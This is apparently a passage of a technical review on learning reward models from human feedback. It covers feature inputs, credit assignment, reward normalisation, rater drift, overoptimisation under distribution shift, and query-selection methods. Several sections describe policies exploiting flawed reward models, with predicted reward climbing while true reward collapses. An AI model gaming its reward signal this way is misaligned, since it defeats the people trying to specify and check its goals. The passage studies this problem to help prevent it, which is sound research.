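As with the fingertip forces, a reward model can't learn a distinction that its input leaves out. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the example of a robot that attaches a chair leg. If an engineer supplies features such as the angle of the leg and the distance to the chair, the reward model only has to learn a weight for each. To avoid depending on the engineer's list, Mehta and Losey train a neural network on the full state of the robot and the objects, and add to its input any features an engineer supplies.

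Images are harder because a few dozen judgements are too few to train a network to process them. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, first trained a network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 frames from the game Minecraft, with no human feedback. They then froze its image-processing layers and used the feedback to train only two small layers on top. A single image also doesn't show motion, which may be why Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model the last four frames. With language models, the reward model usually receives the prompt and the complete answer, and returns one number for the pair.

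### Dividing a judgement among steps

The grasping system needed only one number per rollout. Many policy learners need a reward at every step, although the instructor judges a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore predict a reward for each step and put the sum over the clip into the Bradley–Terry formula. A judgement constrains only the sum, so a two-step clip worth 2 could consist of steps worth 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. The model can distinguish these possibilities when similar steps appear in other clips with different outcomes. Short clips have fewer steps to divide the reward among, which is one advantage of judging a clip of one or two seconds rather than a whole game.

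Live feedback also arrives late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note that people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Their wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to any of about 20 recent actions. TAMER, Knox and Stone's button-press system, divides the signal among the recent actions. MacGlashan and colleagues shifted the signal back by six steps, then gave older actions exponentially less credit. For ordinary feedback, each step back multiplied the credit by 0.95, which halves it in about half a second. For a special reward of +4, the factor was 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the credit. Training took less than two minutes per behaviour, so this reward gave credit to nearly everything the robot had done.

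### Rescaling after each refit

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 100 to the predicted reward of every step leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, provided the two clips are equally long. Such a shift can still change the policy if an attempt can end early, because positive rewards at every step encourage the agent to keep going and negative ones encourage it to stop, whatever the instructor wanted. The spread of predicted rewards can also change from one refit to the next. For example, it can widen because new comparisons are more consistent.

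Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the predictions to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Predictions of 3, 5 and 7 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do predictions of 30, 50 and 70. Without this step, a tenfold increase in spread would make the updates of a simple policy-gradient method ten times as large. The predictions would also outweigh any fixed term added to the reward, such as an exploration bonus or the KL penalty in RLHF. REPS, the policy learner in the grasping system, is unaffected by the change in scale because its η grows in proportion to the rewards, which leaves the weights the same.

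Normalising the reward returns its mean to zero even if every rollout has improved, so the normalised reward can't show progress from one round to the next.

### Allowing for mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model makes errors likely only when the gap between two rollouts is small. At a gap of 10, the probability that the instructor prefers the worse rollout is about 1 in 22,000. Real instructors press the wrong key or look away more often than that, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the instructor answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. In the earlier example, 0.73 becomes 0.71. The change matters most for blatant mistakes. At a gap of 10, a wrong answer now adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it changes the reward model much less.

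The noise term in the grasping system covers random errors in ratings, which shrink with repetition, but it does not correct for one instructor being consistently harsher than another. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, lists inconsistency between raters and difficulty in calibrating scales among the known weaknesses of scores. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants could choose how many rating classes to use, and they used between four and 12. Pooling such ratings without adjustment would mix differences between people with differences between rollouts.

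### Instructors who judge against recent behaviour

A single instructor's ratings can also shift during training. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested it in 2017. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 (labelled as a mild electric shock) to 50 (for praise and treats).

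The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two attempts, it either crossed the green squares (bad), took a detour around them (alright), or took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third, every dog took the detour. The ratings of the first step of that third attempt, which was the same step for everyone, were:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
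| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised an action when it followed bad behaviour and punished the same action otherwise. Tiredness can't explain this, because all participants had reached the same point in the session. They had heard in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so part of the effect may come from that description rather than from watching the dog.

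The results are more consistent with people judging the agent against its recent behaviour than against a standard that rises steadily with its skill. A steadily rising standard would make ratings lowest after good behaviour, but they were slightly lower after the detour, though not significantly. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues with its current policy, and V is the average of Q over the actions that policy would choose. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of +1 for an agent that always picks the worst, and −1 for an agent that always picks the best.

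A reward model that predicts one fixed value per action can't fit both groups' ratings. Trained with squared error on equal numbers of ratings from the "bad" and "alright" groups, it would settle near −4, which matches neither group's average. MacGlashan and colleagues showed a related failure with TAMER on their robot. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large value. When they later rewarded it just once for staying still, that single small reward lowered the learned value, and the robot drove off.

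An alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model and uses each feedback signal directly as an estimate of the advantage to adjust the policy. With COACH, a robot learned all five behaviours tested, while TAMER failed at the two that required combining simpler behaviours. One of the COACH paper's co-authors did the training and knew which feedback strategies the method supports. Christiano and colleagues object that this kind of learning happens only during attempts on which a person gives feedback, which they consider infeasible for long training.

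Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to raw images and counted the feedback. In two Minecraft tasks, the agent learned in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Most early signals were negative, and feedback had almost stopped by the end, when the agent behaved correctly. The two trainers had again co-written the paper, so the counts are weak evidence of how an untrained person would behave. But if the pattern is general, a reward model that treats silence as a rating of zero would learn to assign zero reward to correct behaviour.

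Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a stricter instructor is equally strict about both clips. They don't help if the instructor starts to care about something new, such as smoothness once the grasp is secure. Comparisons made only within a round also don't show how good its rollouts are relative to those of other rounds.

### Anchors and repeated ratings

One way to detect a shift in the instructor's standard is to keep a few recorded rollouts as anchors and ask the instructor to rate them again in later rounds, mixed in with new ones. The recordings never change, so a lasting change in their ratings must come from the instructor.

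Suppose a failed grasp is rated −800 in both the first and eighth rounds, while a decent one falls from 600 to 450. The instructor has become stricter about decent grasps but not about failures. A straight line through these two anchors converts new ratings to the old scale, so a 500 in the eighth round becomes about 656. A single anchor would not show whether the scale had stretched or shifted.

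Repeated ratings within a single round show how much ratings change from noise alone. If rating errors have a standard deviation of 50, the difference between two ratings of the same rollout has a standard deviation of about 71. A drop of 150 on one anchor would then suggest drift, and an average drop of 150 over four anchors would be hard to explain by chance. Instructors may remember a recording and repeat their earlier answer, which would hide both noise and drift.

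Zhao and colleagues used anchors for a different purpose, to put rankings built from comparisons on a 1-to-5 scale. Their anchors were paintings at different score levels whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. With anchors, two methods of computing the scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. This supports using anchors to fix a scale, but the study didn't test whether anchors can track one person's changing standard.

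Kharyal and colleagues instead let the rating scale change. Their method starts with several fine-grained classes for poor behaviour, then merges them into one "low quality" class as better rollouts appear. This suits an instructor who no longer cares which of two failures was worse, but it doesn't detect when a rollout once rated "good" would now be rated "okay".

Re-rating anchors also uses up queries. The first grasping trial used only six ratings, so re-rating two anchors once would have increased the instructor's work by a third. In a system that collects hundreds of judgements, re-rating two anchors once would add very little work.

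## Why the reward model becomes wrong as the policy changes

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The problem can occur even when the reward model has only one input. Suppose that input is the hand's grip force x, which the policy can set anywhere from 0 to 10. The true reward is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x = 5, so the hand can grip too weakly or too hard. The reward model can only be a straight line, and the ratings contain no noise.

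Early in training, the policy tries forces of 0, 1 and 2, and the instructor rates them 0, 9 and 16. The best-fitting line has a slope of 8 and is within 0.7 of all three ratings. A policy that maximises the predicted reward now jumps to a force of 10, where the line predicts about 80 and the true reward is 0.

New ratings reveal this mistake but don't fix it. The instructor rates forces of 8, 9 and 10 as 16, 9 and 0. A line fitted to these three ratings has a slope of −8 and sends the policy back to 0. A line fitted to all six ratings has a slope of 0, so it predicts 8.3 for every force and gives the policy no guidance.

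Now let the policy move only one unit per round, starting from x = 1, and fit the line each time to two fresh ratings, one unit to either side:

| Policy at x | Fresh ratings at | Slope of the line | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 4 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 and 6 | 0 | 25 |

The policy reaches the optimum in four moves. In every round the line is badly wrong over most of the range, but it gives the right direction from the policy's current position.

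Small steps don't help without new ratings. If the policy keeps following the first line, it moves past 5 and on to 10. The predicted reward climbs from 8 to 80, while the true reward rises from 9 to 25 and then falls to 0. This is overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

Adding new ratings to the old ones isn't quite enough either. Suppose the reward model is trained on one rating for every whole number from 0 to one unit past the policy, all weighted equally. Its slope is then 9 − x, so the policy stops at 9, where the true reward is only 9. The early ratings are correct, but they keep the slope positive long after the policy has left the region they describe.

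### The best fit depends on the policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same argument for reward models in general. Let π₁ be the policy whose outputs people compared, and πᵢ the policy after some updates. Write L(θ; π) for the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons of outputs from policy π. Let θ° be the parameters that minimise this loss for π₁, and θ* the parameters that minimise it for πᵢ. By definition,

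L(θ°; πᵢ) ≥ L(θ*; πᵢ)

As the data grow, ordinary training on the old comparisons approaches θ°, but the right parameters for the current policy are θ*. The two generally differ if no parameters reproduce the human reward exactly, because the model can't be accurate everywhere and training makes its errors small where the data are. In the example, θ° is the line with slope 8 and θ* is the line with slope −8, and collecting more ratings between 0 and 2 would not change θ°.

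Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. An estimate is inconsistent if it doesn't approach the right value as the amount of data grows. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

How much this matters depends on how badly the model class fits. A large neural network can represent far more than a straight line, so the unavoidable error could be small. But flexibility does not make up for a missing input. Suppose the instructor in the grasping system also cares about scratches on the box, which the fingertip forces don't reveal. The best prediction for a given set of forces is the average rating of the grasps that produce them. If a later policy produces the same forces but scratches the box more often, that average changes, and even a perfectly flexible model trained on the earlier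 grasps would be out of date.

Refitting alone may not solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to old comparisons resembling the current policy's outputs, but they say that even this need not lead to the best policy. For example, the line with slope −8 is nearly perfect for the policy at 9, yet training on it moves the policy to the wrong end of the range.

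A small experiment used two-dimensional actions, a bumpy true reward and a reward model with only four hidden units. Accuracy was the share of pairs drawn from the current policy that the reward model ranked correctly. It fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the true reward improved at first and then got worse.

### A flexible model with too few ratings

If the reward model in the grip example can instead be a quadratic curve, three exact ratings at 0, 1 and 2 determine the whole curve. The policy can then jump straight to 5, and the shift in behaviour does no harm.

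A small error in a rating can make the reward model's predictions very wrong far from the data. Suppose the instructor rates the force of 1 as 8 instead of 9. The ratings are now 0, 8 and 16, which lie on a straight line, so the fitted curve again predicts 80 at x = 10, an error of 80 points.

This error, unlike the straight line's, shrinks with more data. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction at x = 10 has a standard deviation of about 99 with one rating at each of the three forces, and about 1 with 10,000 ratings at each. More ratings in the old region can work in principle, but rating a few grasps near x = 10 would take far less work.

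Ackermann and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of error. Part of it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, so halving that part takes four times as much data. The bound applies to behaviour like that in the training data. Their reweighted model has to be accurate for a newer policy, and its bound is W times as large, where W is the largest factor by which the change of policy has multiplied the probability of any pair of outputs. If a single pair has become 1,000 times as likely, the bound is therefore at least 1,000 times as large.

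A reward model can have a low average error on the initial policy's behaviour and still be very inaccurate on a later policy's. Suppose the initial policy makes a certain odd grasp once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, and a test on a few hundred of the initial policy's grasps would almost certainly miss it. If the policy learns to make that grasp every time, the reward model's average error rises to 100. According to a summary by Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy's true reward is far below the best achievable.

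### Overrated and underrated behaviour

Policy training does not affect all reward-model errors equally. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's probability under the starting policy by exp(R̂/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes policy-induced shift as this kind of exponential reweighting. The weights in REPS, the grasping system's policy learner, have the same form.

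In an example with β = 1, three behaviours are equally good and start out equally common. The reward model rates one correctly, overrates another by 3 and underrates the last by 3. After training, the overrated behaviour is about 20 times as common as the correctly rated one, and the underrated behaviour is about one-twentieth as common. An instructor who judges random samples from the new policy will see the overrated behaviour about 400 times as often as the underrated one.

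Behaviour that the reward model overrates tends to get corrected while feedback continues, but behaviour it underrates gets few new ratings, so the predicted reward stays too low. In the grip example, the line through all six ratings predicts a reward of 8.3 for a force of 5, when the true reward is 25. A policy that stays near either end of the force range never tries a force of 5, so it never produces a rating that would reveal the error.

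After many rounds, most of the large errors that remain are probably underestimates. These are hard to notice because comparing the final policy's predicted and true rewards covers only what that policy does. The two can agree closely even though a much better behaviour exists.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the corrections stop. They trained agents on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program replaced the instructor and chose the clip with the higher game score. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. The compared clips covered less than one per cent of the agent's experience. They retrained the reward model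 every 100,000 steps.

For each game, they then took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs they plotted for these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

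The frozen models had learned from a full schedule of comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference from the original runs. The comparisons described the first agent's behaviour, and the new agent could find errors in the reward models that the first had not encountered. Ibarz and colleagues trace some of these errors to timing. The reward models matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

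They saw this kind of exploitation persist only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the score then recovered. This supports the claim that overrated behaviour gets corrected, at least when the instructor is a program that always has access to the score.

Human instructors were less reliable. When the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, a problem Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". New ratings can't correct an overrated behaviour if the instructor keeps approving of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. This may be a case of underrated behaviour, since an agent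 that avoids every risk produces few clips of risks that paid off, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

### Overoptimisation curves

The Atari runs showed that training on a frozen reward model can fail, but not how far such training can safely go. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated instructor and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

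They then optimised a policy against each frozen model using both reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Best-of-n changes the output without training the policy, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

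```
best-of-n                 R(d) = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning    R(d) = d (α − β log d)
```

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they erode. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The true reward in the grip example, x(10 − x), has the best-of-n form with α = 10 and β = 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

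Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gains lasted longer. More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas going over the same ones four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

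Noise in the reward model can't explain the whole pattern. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high predictions then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected true gain is the predicted gain multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80 per cent of any predicted gain is real, so the gain is smaller than predicted but never becomes a loss. The measured reward did fall, however, and Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping.

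The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. Suppose people supply new comparisons k times, so that each reward model has to cover only a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a frozen model is βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. It comes entirely from the β term, so the loss due to noise remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected the formula to fail for very small steps.

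A KL penalty, though widely used, did not raise the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It made training stop closer to that policy, much as stopping early would, though this result may depend on the training settings. The experiment also leaves out human error, because the simulated instructor's score is correct by definition. Real raters may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

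Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well.

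### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and M comparisons are available. The average gain in true reward is then at most

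σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning resembles choosing the tallest person from a crowd. The expected height of the tallest grows very slowly with the size of the crowd, and the comparisons limit how many people one can measure.

With p = 1, the ceiling set by the data is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by just over a third. The useful limit on the policy's KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3.

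The experiments used a simulated instructor with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but √M fitted much worse (0.803). The fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, so a threshold near 2,000 is unlikely. The newer reward models may lack one because they started from better language models.

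Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, rather than training a policy. Their theory also assumes that the choice of pairs to compare doesn't depend on what is known about the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. The slow growth is therefore a limit of using one fixed set of comparisons. It doesn't apply when an instructor judges new behaviour in every round, which is a good reason to collect ratings in every round.

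### Recent measurements of accuracy

The problem persists in newer reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey models that judge reasoning and find that many still become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also warn that a high accuracy score may not lead to good results in reinforcement learning.

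*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts which model will improve a policy most. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard set of test questions. RewardBench2 accuracy was even negatively correlated with improvement. The comparison involved a change in prompts rather than in the policy's answers, but it shows that a reward model's accuracy on one set of data may mean little on another.

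The reward model's accuracy doesn't always decline during training, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on rewards from a judge whose stated confidence had been adjusted beforehand to match how often it was right. Over a run of 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, as measured against an answer key.

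This is a direct measurement on the policy's own changing answers, and it contradicts any claim that a fixed reward model must soon fail. But 100 steps is a short run, and the questions had answers that could be checked against a key. The policy trained on groups of eight answers, and in 57 per cent of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which gave it almost nothing to learn from. The policy may not have moved far enough to find the judge's mistakes.

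## Choosing which behaviour the instructor rates

The instructor can rate only a small share of each round's behaviour. One option is to rate a random sample of the policy's current behaviour, which keeps the reward model accurate on that behaviour. Another is to rate the behaviour the reward model is least sure about. A more demanding method is to choose the behaviour whose rating would most change the next policy. The choice of method matters most when the reward model is uncertain about something the policy no longer does. For example, the model may be uncertain whether a dropped box should score −700 or −850, but neither score would make a competent policy start dropping boxes.

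### Three acquisition functions

The three usual acquisition functions calculate a query's score from the reward model's prediction μ and standard deviation σ. Let f* be the best rating so far, and ξ a small margin by which a new grasp should beat it. The formulas are:

```
probability of improvement    Φ(M)     where M = (μ − f* − ξ) / σ
expected improvement          (μ − f* − ξ) Φ(M) + σ φ(M)
upper confidence bound        μ + c σ
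```

Φ(M) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below M, and φ(M) is the height of its bell curve at M. Probability of improvement counts a tiny gain as much as a huge one, so it favours grasps close to the best one so far. Expected improvement also accounts for the size of the gain. The upper confidence bound scores each grasp by an optimistic guess, and c sets how optimistic it is.

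Daniel and colleagues give a recommended formula for c, which grows with the number of ratings n and the number of features d:

c = √(2 log(n^(d/2+2) π² / 3δ))

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With five features, ten ratings and δ = 0.1, c is about 5.3, so uncertainty dominates the score.

In an invented example, the best rating so far is 400 and ξ is 0. Grasp A is similar to the best-rated grasp, B is less similar to the grasps the instructor has rated, and C is unlike any of them.

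| Grasp | μ | σ | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 390 | 60 | **0.43** | 19 | 708 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 0.31 | **79** | 2,320 |
| C | 0 | 500 | 0.21 | 60 | **2,650** |

Each function picks a different grasp. The choice of function also affects how often the system requests a rating, because the grasp with the highest score still has to pass the test σ/√β > λ. If the noise in the instructor's ratings has a standard deviation of 50, the ratio σ/√β is 1.2 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C. Probability of improvement picks A, which fails the test if λ is 1.3, so the system doesn't request a rating in that round. With either of the other two functions, it would request one.

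### Tests on the simulated arm

Daniel and colleagues compared the three functions on the simulated five-link arm, along with GP-Hedge, a mixture that favours whichever function has picked the outcomes with the highest predicted rewards. All four reached similar final rewards, but with considerably different numbers of queries. The upper confidence bound led to the most queries. Probability of improvement needed the fewest and ended with the lowest reward. Daniel and colleagues used probability of improvement on the real hand because they mainly wanted to save the instructor's time.

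When they varied λ, performance was stable up to 1.3. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half but moderately reduced performance, which began to degrade more clearly at 2. When they changed λ by an order of magnitude, the arm failed to learn the task.

Such small changes in λ matter because σ in this version includes the rating noise. After removing the noise from σ, a λ of 1.3 requires the uncertainty about the instructor's real opinion to be 0.83 times the noise, and a λ of 1.5 requires 1.12 times, about a third more. The real hand learned to grasp with λ at 3, so the best value depends on the task.

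They also tested the rule that ends a round's queries when the highest-scoring outcome already has a rating. Without it, the system moves on to the next best outcome. With the rule, which adds no parameter to tune, the arm performed equally well in the end and needed considerably fewer ratings.

### Expected policy divergence

All three functions were designed to find the maximum of an unknown function, and none of them takes the policy into account. On the arm, probability of improvement kept producing queries after the policy had stopped improving. For their 2015 journal version, Daniel and colleagues therefore designed an acquisition function called expected policy divergence, which estimates how much a rating would change the next policy. The calculation has six steps:

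1. Update the policy using the current reward model, and keep the result π̃ as a baseline.
2. Take a candidate outcome o and imagine a rating R for it, drawn from the reward model's own prediction.
3. Add the imagined rating to the data and refit the reward model, which also changes the predictions for similar outcomes.
4. Go back to the original policy and update it using the refitted reward model, which gives π*.
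5. Measure the KL divergence of π* from π̃.
6. Repeat with other plausible ratings and take the average.

In symbols, the score is

EPD(o) = E_R[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

and the system requests a rating only if the score reaches a threshold κ. Both updates start from the same policy and use the same reward data apart from the imagined rating, so only that rating can make them differ.

For example, suppose that REPS, the policy learner from the grasping system, weights three grasps with predicted rewards of 400, 200 and −800. The last two predictions are each uncertain by 300 points either way. With η at 200, REPS gives the grasps 73, 27 and 0.2 per cent of the weight in the next policy. For simplicity, assume that η stays fixed and that an imagined rating changes only the prediction for the grasp it rates.

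A rating of 500 for the middle grasp would raise its weight from 27 to 62 per cent, while a rating of −100 would lower it to 8 per cent. The average divergence is about 0.20. For the worst grasp, a rating of −500 or −1100 would leave its weight below 1 per cent, and the average divergence is about 0.003. With κ at 0.02, the value used for the arm, the system would request a rating for the middle grasp but not for the worst one, although its estimates for both are equally uncertain.

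Instead of drawing many imagined ratings at random, Daniel and colleagues used two, one standard deviation above and below the prediction. They left out the prediction because a rating equal to it does not change the expected rewards. This version needed the fewest queries. Using only the lower value worked about as well, while using only the upper one led to more queries. For policies with more than about 20 parameters, computing the divergence between the full distributions can become numerically unstable, so they computed it from the REPS weights, as in the example.

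On the arm, expected policy divergence reached about the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer queries. It made most of its queries early and stopped querying after about 400 of the 900 rollouts, when the policy had converged. Daniel and colleagues then removed the stopping rule and the limit that allowed queries only about the latest batch, both of which had kept the number of queries down. Without these restrictions, probability of improvement needed almost twice as many ratings, while expected policy divergence needed about as many as before.

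The pendulum task was to swing a hanging pole upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the robot first had to swing the pole the other way to build momentum. In simulation, expected policy divergence gave slightly better results than probability of improvement while using less than half the queries. On a real robot, the reward model received two features, one for how far the pole was from upright and one for its energy. The robot learned the swing in all three trials, using about eight queries on average. In the last trial, it learned to swing back and forth twice before the final push.

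These results support the idea, but the real-robot trials used only one acquisition function, and none of the tests compared expected policy divergence with random queries. The threshold κ also needed tuning, and was 0.02 for the arm, 0.001 for the simulated pendulum and 0.005 for the real one.

A more serious weakness is that the imagined ratings come from the reward model itself. If the model is confidently wrong about a behaviour, every imagined rating is close to its wrong prediction, so the policy hardly changes and the system does not request the rating that would expose the mistake. This function gives the same result whether the policy has converged on an overrated behaviour or a good one. Some of the late queries from probability of improvement may therefore be useful checks, even when they don't improve the policy.

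### Disagreement among several reward models

Expected policy divergence refits the reward model at least once for every candidate. This is quick for a Gaussian process with a dozen ratings, but much slower for a neural network. An ordinary neural network also doesn't produce a standard deviation for its predictions. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The instructor then rates the behaviour for which the models' predictions differ most.

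With comparisons, the usual score is the variance of the predicted preference across the ensemble. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used a related score for labels such as "good" and "unsafe". If model i predicts the label probabilities pᵢ and p̄ is the average over m models, the score is

(1/m) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Suppose two of four models give a grasp a 90 per cent chance of success and the other two give it 10 per cent. The score is 0.53 bits. If all four give it 50 per cent, the score is 0, although the average prediction is the same. In the first case, a label would show which models are right. In the second, all four models make the same prediction, so the expected information from one more label is zero.

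But agreement doesn't prove that the models are right. In the earlier grip example, every straight line fitted to the first three ratings would make the same large error at a force of 10. Ensembles can detect errors that depend on the random start of training, but not errors that all the models share because of their design or data.

### Rating behaviour before it happens

Like the grasping system, the methods described so far can only collect ratings of behaviour that has already occurred. Reddy and colleagues removed this restriction with ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, usually from random exploration, and then uses that model to construct hypothetical behaviour for the instructor to label. The agent acts on the reward model only after that model has learned from these labels.

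Each hypothetical rollout τ maximises

J(τ) + w log p(τ)

where J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is how likely the learned model considers the rollout, and w sets the balance between an informative query and a realistic one. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, each with a different purpose:

- The ensemble's disagreement finds behaviour whose label would change the reward model.
- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
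- Low predicted reward adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which is otherwise rare in the data.
- Distance from earlier queries widens the range of the data, which helps most early on.

ReQueST was tested on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game, always with simulated instructors. In the navigation task, the agent started close to the goal and far from a trap during training, but near the trap during testing. Two comparison methods collected labels only from behaviour in the training environment, so their reward models never learned about the trap, and 75 per cent of their test runs failed. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

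The reward model in that experiment extrapolated much like the straight line in the grip example. The initial demonstrations ran up and to the right, from neutral ground into the goal, and the model predicted that going further in that direction would be good. The first queries with high predicted reward therefore landed in the far corner, beyond the goal. The simulated instructor labelled them neutral, and later ones fell inside the goal. The labels corrected the model's overestimate before any agent could exploit it.

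Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the navigation test made success very hard for the comparison methods, because an agent starting near the goal rarely reaches the trap. A fairer comparison used random samples from the same model of the environment, which could include the trap. In that comparison, ReQueST performed clearly better in car racing and learned faster in the other two tasks. When the agent was tested in its training environment, ReQueST did no better, and sometimes worse, than the methods that used real behaviour.

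The importance of each acquisition function depended on the task. Leaving out disagreement hurt results for digits and navigation, while in car racing the biggest loss came from leaving out the queries with low predicted reward. The need for realistic queries also varied. In navigation, the best queries were generated without the likelihood term, but in car racing they had to be physically possible. Unrealistic clips could also be hard for a person to interpret.

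ReQueST first has to learn a model of the environment. The random exploration used for this can itself reach unsafe states, though the same model can then serve many tasks. For a hand that grasps objects, the model would have to predict contact and slipping well enough for the instructor to judge the result, which may be harder than collecting a few more real grasps.

### Informative queries that don't help the policy

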